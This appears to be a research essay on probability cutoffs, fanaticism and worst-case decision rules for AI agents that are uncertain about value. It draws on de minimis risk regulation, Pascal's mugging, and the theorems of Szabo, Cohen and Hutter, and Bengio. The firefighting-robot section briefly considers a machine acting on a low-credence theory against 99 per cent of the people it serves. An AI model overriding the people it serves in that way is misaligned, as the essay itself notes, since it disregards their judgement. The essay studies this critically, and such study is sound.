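If two agents each make 200 decisions with a 0.005 chance of grave harm per decision, both should expect one harmful decision on average, since 200 × 0.005 = 1. An agent whose risks are independent will probably cause harm once or twice. An agent whose risks all depend on one shared hypothesis will almost certainly cause none, but has a small chance of causing harm all 200 times. If the harm can happen only once, as with extinction, the independent risks are far worse. If each decision adds its own harm, the expected totals are equal, so the shared hypothesis is just as serious,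 and the expected loss that a cutoff excludes grows with every decision even though the credence stays the same.

Ignoring independent risks one at a time can lead to disaster. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses a case from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth. A billion people could each take a moderately costly action that independently reduces the risk by one in a billion. If each of them ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody acts. If each action is firing a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting the asteroid, firing all billion missiles would deflect it about 63 per cent of the time.

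Kosonen considers a repair in which people ask whether they could make a difference together. The right choice then depends on how many others face similar choices, possibly in distant galaxies, and people need some way of deciding which others to include.

Credences in different hypotheses add up too, even within a single decision. Suppose an agent has a credence of 73 per cent in one favourite hypothesis and 0.9 per cent in each of thirty warning hypotheses, under which the ambitious action does grave harm for different reasons. Its credence that the action does grave harm is 27 per cent, yet a floor of 0.01 discards every warning. At the corresponding settings, the alpha rule admits 18 of the warnings, the beta rule 29 and the ratio rule all thirty. The thirty dangers are different, so the failure doesn't come from splitting one hypothesis into near-copies. If each warning hypothesis instead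 implied that a different action does grave harm, an agent that took all thirty actions would have a 27 per cent chance of doing grave harm with one of them.

### The jump at the line

Suppose the agent uses a floor of 0.01 and its credence in H3 is 1.01 per cent. It admits H3, so the ambitious action's lowest score is −1,000 and the agent takes the modest action. If its credence in H3 falls to 0.99 per cent, the ambitious action's lowest score rises to 80, above the modest action's 50, so the agent takes the ambitious action instead. This change in credence raises the ambitious action's expected value by only about 0.2 points.

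Any rule for choosing between separate actions must switch from one to another somewhere. Under the expected-value rule, the actions have equal averages at that point, so an agent whose credences are slightly off loses almost nothing in expectation. The agent has little reason to prefer either action near a 3.4 per cent credence in H3, where the average comes to favour the modest one. With the floor, the ambitious action goes from much the worst option to the best when H3 is excluded. An agent that can only estimate H3's credence as "about 1 per cent" therefore has to base its choice on a more precise figure than it can justify.

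The philosopher Martin Peterson raised this problem in 2002 for thresholds in risk regulation. As Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) report in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, he asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. He answered that the limit is vague, with no sharp boundary between risks that are clearly negligible and risks that clearly aren't. This may be true of our judgments about risk, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that must either count H3 or leave it out should count it at 0.99 per cent.

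### De minimis risks

Peterson was writing about *de minimis* risks, risks small enough to ignore. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of a driver who ignores the risk of a fatal accident. Adler defines a de minimis test broadly, as any step in a decision procedure that checks whether an outcome's probability is below a low threshold and lets the answer affect the choice. The outcome can be that a certain scientific model is true, so a credibility cutoff on hypotheses closely resembles a de minimis test.

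The table gives levels that Adler found in American regulation in 2007, followed by three that philosophers and mathematicians have proposed for decisions in general.

| Setting | Level |
|---|---|
| Cancer from an inactive waste site, at reasonable maximum exposure | 1 in 1,000,000 over a lifetime |
| Cancer from certain food additives, for a heavy consumer | 1 in 1,000,000 over a lifetime |
| Cancer from a workplace substance | Well below 1 in 1,000 over a lifetime |
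| Prompt death from a nuclear reactor accident nearby | 1 in 2,000,000 a year |
| Flood larger than many levees are designed to hold | 1 in 100 a year |
| Earthquake stronger than building codes typically allow for | 1 in 475 a year |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion |

Buffon set his cutoff at the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. According to Kosonen, Condorcet used the difference between the daily chances of death at 47 and at 37, since that difference would worry nobody. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues for treating very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake. He derives his cutoff from his willingness to pay $50 for a coin-tossing game whose expected prize is infinite.

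These levels measure different things, and a risk that is low per year or per person can be substantial over decades or across a population. A flood with a 1 per cent chance each year has about a 26 per cent chance of occurring within 30 years. A lifetime cancer risk of one in a million means about 300 expected cases among 300 million people.

Attempts to base the cutoff on something other than custom have run into problems. One proposal treats a man-made risk as negligible if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same type, but natural risks can be serious, as with the radioactive gas radon. Another ignores risks whose effects nobody could detect afterwards. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat Sven Ove Hansson's reply that detectability depends on the background risk. If a substance raises the chance of death by half a percentage point from almost zero, investigators can identify the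 victims. If it raises the chance from 10 to 10.5 per cent, they cannot distinguish the extra deaths from ordinary variation, though the substance kills just as many people.

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no fixed probability cutoff could be right because the number of people exposed matters. Peterson thought nobody would doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, but in a population of 10²⁰ that risk would mean 100 million expected deaths. If the cutoff depends on the population, someone must decide which population to consider. Officials who judge a risk town by town may find it negligible in each town and ignore it, even though someone in the country is almost certain to die of it. To judge the risk for everyone over time, a regulator assessing one new chemical would have to predict which other chemicals people will introduce later, which no real regulator can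 do.

An agent with a list of value hypotheses is better placed than the regulator because it can add up the credences it is about to exclude and see whether the total is large, which is in effect what the beta rule does. The total won't include hypotheses that nobody has listed.

Smith tries to avoid the adding-up problem by basing the threshold on abnormality, meaning how much special explanation an outcome would require. Suppose a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos, and no chance of containing both. With a probability threshold of 1 in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type separately but not the 1 in 10,000 chance that the house contains one or the other. Abnormality doesn't add up, because finding one or the other would be only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal type.

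In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reply that the most abnormal events can be the most harmful. Extreme levels of radon, for example, are more abnormal and more dangerous than ordinary ones, so a threshold based on abnormality could exclude the cases that matter most. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers their objections and suggests ways to modify the theory.

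Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the principle rates the paints as equally good, although the safer paint is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. The same problem arises with value hypotheses when two actions score identically on every admitted hypothesis but one would be a disaster under an excluded hypothesis.

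Using the excluded hypotheses to break ties helps only when the options are otherwise equal. It works for the paints as described, but if the safe paint cost one cent more, the agent would buy the dangerous one. Kosonen adds that agents who follow tie-breaking rules still choose dominated options in more complicated cases, and that agents who ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave them with a sure loss.

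### Limited attention

The best defence of a cutoff is that nobody can consider every possibility. Adler accepts this for scientific models. An analyst estimating how a toxin's effects vary with dose could draw infinitely many curves, and would give many of them some credence, but can work with only a few. Adler argues that an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would not need a cutoff, because the expected-value formula gives an improbable outcome less weight without excluding it. For real officials a cutoff may be justified as a shortcut, but Adler concludes that nobody has a good method for telling justified shortcuts from unjustified ones. Clear numerical limits might also help to hold officials to account, although people can dispute the risk estimates behind them.

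Lundgren and Stefánsson deny that the de minimis principle saves effort, since applying it properly would mean examining all of a decision-maker's risks together. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022), they respond to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues that we may round a low probability down to zero when our evidence is too imprecise to distinguish the two. It separates low chances in a model we trust, such as the 1 in 38 chance of a given number at a well-regulated roulette table, from low credences that reflect doubt about which model is right. Such credences are often imprecise. With a ruler marked only in centimetres, we can't distinguish a board 10.4 cm wide from one 10.6 cm wide, and with the evidence we have, we often can't distinguish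 a probability of one in a billion from zero.

This gives the threshold a basis but offers little support for ignoring H3, whose credence of 2.9 per cent is far from zero. Rethink Priorities also concedes that rounding down can look reckless. If a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million, treating it as zero means giving up a possible chance of survival to save the cost of a missile. Rethink Priorities suggests acting on a higher figure within the range when underestimating the chance would be much worse than overestimating it. Its case for rounding down is stronger when acting and not acting carry comparable dangers, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

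An agent has limited attention, so its list of hypotheses must end somewhere. That limit is a weaker reason for removing H3, because H3 is already on the list with a score for every action, and keeping it takes only a little more arithmetic. But keeping every warning that someone happens to think of can bias the agent. Rethink Priorities cautions against considering the possibility that a new technology will avert a catastrophe while ignoring the possibility that it will hasten one. In the example, waiting scores zero on every hypothesis, and it looks safe partly because nobody has listed a hypothesis on which waiting does grave harm.

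## How a single improbable hypothesis can dictate the choice

A cutoff low enough to admit H4 as well as H3 exposes the agent to fanaticism. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* describes a fanatic as someone who judges a tiny probability of an arbitrarily high value better than a modest value for certain, and traces the term to a 2011 paper by philosopher Nick Bostrom. The same pattern arises with harms when someone will give up anything to avoid a tiny probability of a large enough disaster.

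### Pascal's mugging

The best-known illustration is Yudkowsky's (2007) *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3...) about 7.6 trillion 3s tall. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger than that.

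The problem arises because a very short computer program can calculate such a number. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, assigns a higher starting probability to hypotheses that shorter programs can describe. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by only a few digits, so the probability of the threat falls slightly while the number of victims increases by a vastly larger factor.

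A common objection to Pascal's original wager, which recommends believing in God for the sake of an infinite reward, is that other possible gods might reward the opposite behaviour, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky doubts that this works for finite stakes, because the probabilities would have to cancel exactly. An AI that calculated them would act on any tiny difference that remained. One commenter objected that refusing to pay is as likely to save the victims as to kill them, and another replied that people keep their word more often than they would by chance.

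*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal values happy days of life without limit, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger first offers to pay back ten times the wallet's contents, and Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that he will. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal thinks he is much less likely to pay. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. At that probability, an offer of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected gain of nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

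The offer of money fails because Pascal's credence in it falls at least as fast as the offer rises. With the offer of magic, Pascal has already given a single probability that applies to every promise, so the mugger succeeds by choosing the size of the reward afterwards. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues the dialogue by adding a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

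Kaczmarek compares the mugger with a warlord who, also in return for pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Even if the two bets have the same expected value, many people would refuse the mugger and accept the warlord's terms. Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is a rare event in a model of the world that we believe, whereas the mugger's magic works only in models that we hardly believe. An agent may therefore ignore outcomes that occur only in models with a tiny combined credence.

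Kaczmarek first considers ignoring outcomes that are too far from our picture of the world, averaging the distance over rival models. Suppose two models have a credence of 0.49 each, a third has 0.02, and each places a different event closest to reality. With suitable distances, the two leading models' closest events each have an average distance of 102.49, and the third model's closest event has an average of about 98. A cutoff of 100 then rules out the first two events, so the agent can treat the third as certain even though the model behind it has a credence of only 0.02. To avoid this, Kaczmarek brings credence back into the test.

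The result closely resembles a credibility cutoff and would probably let an agent ignore H4, but it is less clear whether H3's 2.9 per cent is small enough to ignore. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a mugging that involves no magic, using plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### Size times credence, or level alone

The muggings concern facts, but a value hypothesis can control a choice in the same way. Let R(a) again be the average score of action a on all the hypotheses other than H. If those hypotheses on average favour a over b, and H favours b, the expected-value rule selects b when

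p × (V_H(b) − V_H(a)) > (1 − p) × (R(a) − R(b))

H's effect on the choice depends on its credence multiplied by the difference between the two actions' scores under H. If the other hypotheses favour a by 100 points and H has a credence of one in a million, H must favour the other action by about 100 million points to outweigh them. Halving H's credence roughly doubles the difference needed, but if scores are unbounded, H can dictate the choice at any credence above zero.

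Under the worst-case rule, H can dictate the choice with just enough credence to pass the cutoff, even if the actions differ only slightly in value under H. With all four hypotheses admitted, the agent would still wait if each active option scored −1 under H4 instead of −100,000. Waiting scores zero under every hypothesis, so the agent acts only if some other action scores at least zero under all of them.

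Adding H5, a hypothesis on which hardly anything is at stake, makes this starker. We move 0.02 of credence from H1 to H5, and if H5 is true, waiting is better by two points. The agent uses a credence floor of 0.01, so it leaves out H4.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Ambitious | Modest | Waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H1 | 0.58 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| H2 | 0.37 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| H3 | 0.029 | −1,000 | 40 | 0 |
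| H5 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H5 less a million | 0.02 | −1,000,000 | −999,999 | −999,998 |

With H5 as first written, the lowest scores are −1,000, 1 and 0, so the worst-case rule selects the modest action. Subtracting a million from each of H5's scores doesn't change its ranking of the actions or the differences between them. But H5 now gives the lowest score for all three actions, so the worst-case rule selects waiting. The other hypotheses can't change that choice unless one of them gives a score as low. The expected-value rule selects the ambitious action in both cases, by about 4 points.

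Whether the subtraction changes anything real depends on what the common scale covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people's welfare, and the distinction also applies to hypotheses. A unit comparison compares one person's gain or loss with another's, while a level comparison determines who is better off. Adding up welfare requires only unit comparisons, and maximin requires only level comparisons. Maximin's choices therefore stay the same if we apply the same order-preserving transformation to everyone's welfare.

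An agent that averages therefore has to know how much is at stake on one hypothesis compared with another, while an agent that uses the worst-case rule has to know whether the best action on one hypothesis is worse than the worst action on another. It is strange to compare two accounts of value this way. If H5 implies that life is terrible whatever the agent does, the million points may be meaningful, but it is still unclear why they should let H5 determine which action the agent takes.

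TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides on decision rules, lists a requirement called bonus invariance, which says that adding the same bonus or penalty to every action's score under one hypothesis should not change the choice. The worst-case rule violates this requirement. The slides treat the violation as a lesser fault and note that every rule they cover has some failing. Minimax regret satisfies the requirement because it compares each score with the best available under the same hypothesis.

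Designers run into this problem in practice. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a robot treats the reward function it is given as evidence about what its designer wants, draws a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence, and plans for the worst of them. The zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary, so the scores need a reference point. The paper's appendix explains that if the designer shifts the scores so that one action is worth zero on every function, the robot always selects that action unless another is better on every function in the sample.

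The researchers tried three ways to set the zero point of the reward functions. The first assigns zero to the robot's initial state under every function, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second assigns zero to the average of what the robot would have encountered in the environment the designer wrote the reward for, so the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. The third corrects for the total reward available under each function. The second worked best, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between the training and test environments, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. The designer's choice of zero point therefore partly determines what counts as safe.

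Adding an opposite hypothesis can also change the choice. Suppose H4 has a mirror image with the same credence, on which the active options score 0 and waiting scores −100,000. Together the two hypotheses lower every action's average by 100 points, so the expected-value rule again selects the ambitious action. Under the worst-case rule, all three actions now have a lowest score of −100,000, so the agent has no basis for choosing. If we add 100,000 to every score under the mirror image, the expected-value rule still selects the ambitious action, but the worst-case rule selects waiting.

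### The firefighting robot

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) formally define fanaticism and test four rules against that definition. Their hypotheses are ethical theories, and they call the expected-value rule "maximising expected choiceworthiness".

In their example, a robot in a burning building has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right room it can see one collapsed person, who will die without its help. The left room is closed. Four people live there, with a 50 per cent chance of being at home, so choosing that room would save two people on average. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left room, and 0.01 in a deontological theory, which treats rescuing a person in plain danger as close to an absolute duty.

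| Action | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right under both the expected-value rule and the worst-case rule, since the worst score is −1,000 on the right and −10,000 on the left. With these scores, the robot would go left under the expected-value rule only if the credence in the deontological theory fell below about one in 9,000.

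The two rules favour different rooms when the deontological theory is optimistic. Szabo and colleagues imagine a version that scores the left room at 1,000 and the right room at 2,000. Its scores differ by 1,000 points, so the average still favours the right room. But the lowest scores now come from the utilitarian theory, so the worst-case rule favours the left. A large difference between a theory's scores affects the worst-case rule only when those scores are also low.

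Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism using the idea of a *dominant subset*. A subset of theories is dominant if the rule ranks the actions the same way using that subset alone as it does using all the theories, but ranks them differently using only the remaining theories. In the example, the deontological theory alone is a dominant subset.

Dominance is sometimes reasonable. For example, if two theories with equal credence disagree symmetrically, a third theory with a small credence can break the tie. Szabo and colleagues therefore reserve the word "fanatical" for rules that are always open to such dominance. For a number k between 0 and 0.5, a rule is k-fanatical if, for every list of theories and every set of actions, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that form a dominant subset. A rule that is k-fanatical for every such k, however small, is "Pascalian".

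The expected-value rule is Pascalian, and the proof shows how to construct the extra theory. Suppose the existing averages all lie between −100 and 100, so that no two actions differ by more than 200. Take any ranking of the actions that doesn't put the current favourite at the top, and let the new theory score them, from worst to best, 201/k, 402/k, 603/k and so on, where k is the credence in that theory. If k is 0.001, the lowest score is 201,000. Multiplying the scores by k gives 201, 402, 603 and so on. Each step is larger than any difference between the old averages, so the overall ranking matches the new theory's.

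Maximin is also Pascalian, but the extra theory can be much less extreme. It scores the current favourite two points below the lowest score that any existing theory gives to any action, and every other action one point below that lowest score. Each action's minimum score then comes from the new theory, so maximin ranks the favourite last. The construction does not depend on k, and the new theory's scores for the favourite and the other actions differ by only one point.

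Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. For each action, the k-trimmed mean orders the theories from lowest score to highest, removes theories from the bottom as long as their total credence is at most k, does the same from the top, and averages the rest. The highest median is the limiting case of trimming. It scores each action by its weighted median, the value with at most half of the credence below it and at most half above.

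Trimming at k stops the rule from being fanatical at k or below, but not above k. Trimming cannot fully remove a theory with a credence greater than k, so the theory can still dictate the choice if its scores are raised enough. The highest-median rule is not fanatical at any k. The table shows how the rules apply to the robot and to the agent with H1 to H4 all admitted.

| Rule | k-fanatical | Robot | Agent with H1 to H4 |
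|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | For every k | Right | Waiting |
| Maximin | For every k | Right | Waiting |
| Trimmed mean, trimming 0.1 | Only above 0.1 | Left | Ambitious |
| Highest median | Never | Left | Ambitious |

The last column shows the drawback. Szabo and colleagues concede that if one theory has more than half of the credence, the highest median ignores all the others, no matter how much is at stake on them. H1 has a credence of 0.60, so the agent would take the ambitious action even if H3 implied that doing so would destroy everything of value. The trimmed mean gives the same result here, because H3 and H4 together hold only 3 per cent of the credence. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise and leave the exact amount for future work.

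"Never fanatical" also guarantees less than it seems to. A rule is fanatical only if an added theory can dominate its choice on every list, so a single list where this fails is enough to show that the rule is not fanatical. The proof for the median uses a list with one theory, which keeps more than half of the credence whatever is added. On other lists, an improbable theory with modest stakes can easily reverse the median's choice. Suppose two theories have equal credence. One scores action A at 10 and action B at 0, and the other scores A at 0 and B at 9. The medians are 5 for A and 4.5 for B, so the rule selects A. Now add a third theory with a credence of 0.01 that scores A at 1 and B at 8. The medians become 1 for A and 8 for B, so the rule selects B, although the averages, about 4.96 and 4.54, still favour A.

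The definition also counts as domination cases in which a small credence rightly decides the choice. In the robot's case, credence mainly measures a theory's support in society, and a machine that overrides 99 per cent of the people it serves is clearly objectionable. If credence is instead the probability that a hypothesis is correct, a 1 per cent chance of a sufficiently grave wrong can be a good reason to choose differently. The theorems establish which rules let a small credence decide the choice, but they do not establish when it should do so.

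### What the minimum gives up

A numerical example makes it easier to assess Armstrong's complaint that a minimum discards knowledge about trade-offs. Suppose value depends on a large total, such as overall welfare, and on one essential variable without which the total is worth nothing. The agent does not know which of 1,024 variables is essential, so it has 1,024 equally credible hypotheses. One of the variables has already fallen below zero. The total is 1,000,000, and the agent can either do nothing or give up all but one point of it for a one-in-a-billion chance of repairing that variable.

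If the damaged variable is the essential one, doing nothing is worth 0 and the gamble is worth a billionth of a point. On every other hypothesis, doing nothing is worth 1,000,000 and the gamble is worth 1. Averaged across the hypotheses, doing nothing is worth about 999,000 and the gamble about 1. The worst-case rule still selects the gamble, because a billionth is more than zero, and it would do so even if doing nothing were worth a trillion on the other hypotheses.

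A cutoff does little to prevent this, because it limits how improbable the deciding hypothesis can be but not how much the agent will lose by following it. With 50 candidate variables instead of 1,024, for example, each hypothesis has a credence of 0.02 and passes a floor of 0.01. Doing nothing still averages 980,000, but the worst-case rule still selects the gamble.

The usual reply is that the minimum protects against trade-offs that nobody has modelled. An average depends on the designer's credences and the relative sizes of the scores, and it may do terribly in some situations. A minimum does not use the credences, so an agent using it cannot lose a safeguard because someone set a credence too low. Armstrong answers that the designer could build any such advantage into the average, but this is less convincing when designers suspect that their weights are wrong and cannot tell where.

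Even then, the minimum protects mainly against the milder errors. Both rules use the same list of hypotheses, so neither protects a variable that is missing from all of them. In Armstrong's model, misjudging how many of the candidate variables matter mostly rescales parts of the value function, with fairly mild effects, but leaving out a variable or treating an essential one as optional can be disastrous.

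### When stakes grow faster than credences shrink

In the examples so far, an agent that averages can calculate the averages, but for some agents the averages do not exist. Peter de Blanc proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), after he and Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the mugging in 2006. His theorem concerns hypotheses about the environment rather than about value.

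In the model, the environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number from the agent and returns a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and it gives a positive probability to every computable function (one that a program could calculate) that fits the results. These probabilities need not be computable, but they must have a positive lower bound that is. The agent's utility depends on the output, and its absolute value must have a computable lower bound that is itself unbounded. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every untried input is then undefined.

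The proof compares two rates of growth. With all programs listed in order, let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n gives for the untried input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function stays above B forever, because for any such function the list eventually includes programs designed to exceed it. For each program whose output for the untried input is larger than that of every earlier program, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed and gives that input a utility at least as large in absolute value as the program's output.

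The probabilities of these hypotheses cannot shrink fast enough to compensate, because they have a computable lower bound. The reciprocal of that bound grows no faster than some computable function, and B exceeds that function infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each add or subtract at least one point of expected utility, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge to a finite value. So a computable utility function has well-defined expected values for such an agent only if it is bounded.

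*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and chooses among policies. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, in a sense that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then cannot compare policies by expected utility, however much evidence it has collected.

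De Blanc mentions several ways out. The utility function could depend on something other than the agent's perceptions, in which case the theorem does not apply, or it could be uncomputable. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. De Blanc regards a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest remedy, though it is vulnerable to Kosonen's lollipop case. In *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, a forum discussion of the 2007 theorem, someone proposed an agent that escapes the result. A reply pointed out that the agent left out some of the computable functions that fit the data, which amounts to De Blanc's option of considering fewer hypotheses.

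The argument should carry over to value hypotheses if the agent's list includes every computable way of scoring actions, with no common limit on the scores and the same kind of lower limit on credences. A fixed floor or a beta rule would leave finitely many hypotheses, so the average would exist again. But the contributions of the excluded hypotheses do not shrink toward zero further down the list, so the choice could keep changing indefinitely as the cutoff falls.

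How fast credences shrink does not affect whether the worst-case rule breaks down. Suppose that, for every action and every number, the list includes a hypothesis that scores the action below that number. Then no action has a lowest score, and the rule cannot rank the actions until a cutoff removes most of the list.

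## What a cutoff can guarantee

The safety of an agent with a cutoff depends on which hypotheses stay above the cutoff as evidence comes in. Researchers have proved theorems about this for agents whose hypotheses are world-models that also predict the reward for each action. The theorems bear on value because two such models can predict the same events but different rewards.

### A pessimist with a mentor

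Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, it uses its latest observation and reward to update its credences by Bayes' rule. It then admits world-models, from most to least credible, until their combined credence exceeds β. For each policy (a plan for what to do after every possible history), it calculates the expected future reward under each admitted model, giving later rewards less weight, and takes the lowest figure. It prefers the policy with the highest such figure.

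Before acting, the agent decides whether to hand the choice to a mentor, a person or policy that the designers already trust. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its credences, and estimates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent defers. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, and the mentor's estimated value is 0.8. The agent defers with probability one quarter. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is exactly zero, meaning that every available policy is worthless under some admitted model.

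This last condition prevents paralysis. In the running example, an agent that admits H4 waits indefinitely. Cohen and Hutter's agent would instead let the mentor act, and if the mentor took the modest action and no disaster followed, the agent would learn something it could not have learned by waiting. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, so the next reward rules out any model on which the mentor's action yields zero reward. They prove that the worst-case value is zero only finitely many times.

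They also prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's and the chance of deferring shrinks to zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes. Both rely on a lemma that the admitted models come to agree with the truth about what the agent will experience, so the agent becomes less pessimistic in familiar circumstances. The agent also does more than copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads pays 1 and tails only ½. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

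### Events that have never happened

In their main safety theorem, Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make any given event E happen for the first time. E could be the agent cutting off a hospital's power, for example. The designers need not know how to define E, but some program must be able to recognise it from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory.

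The proof uses a warning hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the true world-model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. This hypothesis is on the agent's list because a program for the true model still fits within the limits after a check for E is added. Until E happens, the warning hypothesis and the true model give every observation the same probability, so the odds between them don't change.

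As long as the copy's credence exceeds 1 − β, the agent must include it among the models it considers, because the excluded models have a combined credence below 1 − β. Under the copy, any policy that triggers E now is worth zero, so its worst-case value is zero. The agent therefore does not trigger E itself. It prefers another policy if one has a positive worst-case value, and otherwise it defers.

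The argument can fail only if misleading evidence lowers the agent's credence in the true model, and takes the copy down with it. A result in probability theory called Doob's martingale inequality limits how likely this is: the chance that the truth's credence ever falls to 1/c of its starting level is at most 1/c. To drop out, the copy would have to fall from its prior weight w to 1 − β, so

chance of failure ≤ (1 − β) / w

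If w is 0.00001 and the designers will accept a 5 per cent chance of failure, β must be at least 0.9999995. At a β of 0.99, the formula gives an upper bound of 1,000 on the chance of failure, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

One β can cover many events. Whether the copies stay in the admitted set depends on how far the credence in the true model falls, which is the same for all of them. If that credence stays high enough to protect against one event, it also protects against every event whose copy has at least as much weight. Unfortunately, these include harmless and beneficial events, because the proof doesn't depend on E being bad.

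### Keeping the true theory in the admitted set

Bengio and colleagues prove a different kind of result, in which the hypothesis that has to survive is the true one. Let W be 1 divided by the agent's credence in the true theory, so that W rises as the truth loses credence. Suppose the true theory gives an observation x the probability T(x), and the credence-weighted average over all the theories gives it M(x). By Bayes' rule, observing x changes W to

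W × M(x) / T(x)

Since the true probability of x is T(x), the expected new value of W is the sum of T(x) × W × M(x)/T(x) over the possible observations. The T(x) terms cancel, leaving W times the sum of the M(x). That sum is at most 1, so W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the agent has credence 0.5 that it is fair and 0.5 that it lands heads 90 per cent of the time. W starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the credence in the truth falls to about 0.36 and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the credence rises to about 0.83 and W falls to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected value of W after the toss is the average of 2.8 and 1.2, which is still 2.

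Under Ville's inequality, a positive supermartingale reaches λ times its starting value with a probability of at most 1/λ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price rose twentyfold with a probability above 1/20, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it at that price. Setting λ to 1/δ shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the credence in the truth never drops below δ times its prior.

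An agent that uses the alpha rule admits every theory with a credence of at least α. So if

α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

the admitted set contains the truth at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With a prior of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. The next table applies this to the running example, showing what α has to be if each hypothesis in turn is the true one, and what the agent does at the start if it sets α just below that limit.

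| True hypothesis | Prior | Limit on α when δ = 0.05 | Worst-case choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| H1 | 0.60 | 0.03 | Ambitious |
| H2 | 0.37 | 0.0185 | Modest |
| H3 | 0.029 | 0.00145 | Modest |
| H4 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | Waiting |

An agent that wants this assurance in case H4 is true therefore has to start by waiting. The 0.01 cutoff that looked sensible in the example gives little assurance about H3. If H3 is true, the chance that the cutoff excludes it at some point could be as high as 0.01/0.029, or about 34 per cent. The agent itself would estimate a smaller risk, because it thinks H3 is probably false. Weighting each hypothesis's chance of wrongful exclusion by its prior gives a total of at most 3.1 per cent.

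In general, the limit on α can hardly be improved. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories, in which the first observation is certain under the false theory and has probability δ under the true one, and the theories agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, there is a 5 per cent chance that its credence falls to about 0.000505 and stays there, in which case an α of 0.0006 would exclude it permanently.

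As long as the admitted set contains the true theory, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the highest probability that any admitted theory assigns to it. So if a guardrail blocks every action for which that highest probability exceeds 1 per cent, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never permits an action whose true risk is above 1 per cent. Small independent risks can still add up over many permitted actions. For an agent that uses the worst-case rule, the same condition guarantees that the chosen action is worth at least the lowest value that any admitted theory assigns to it.

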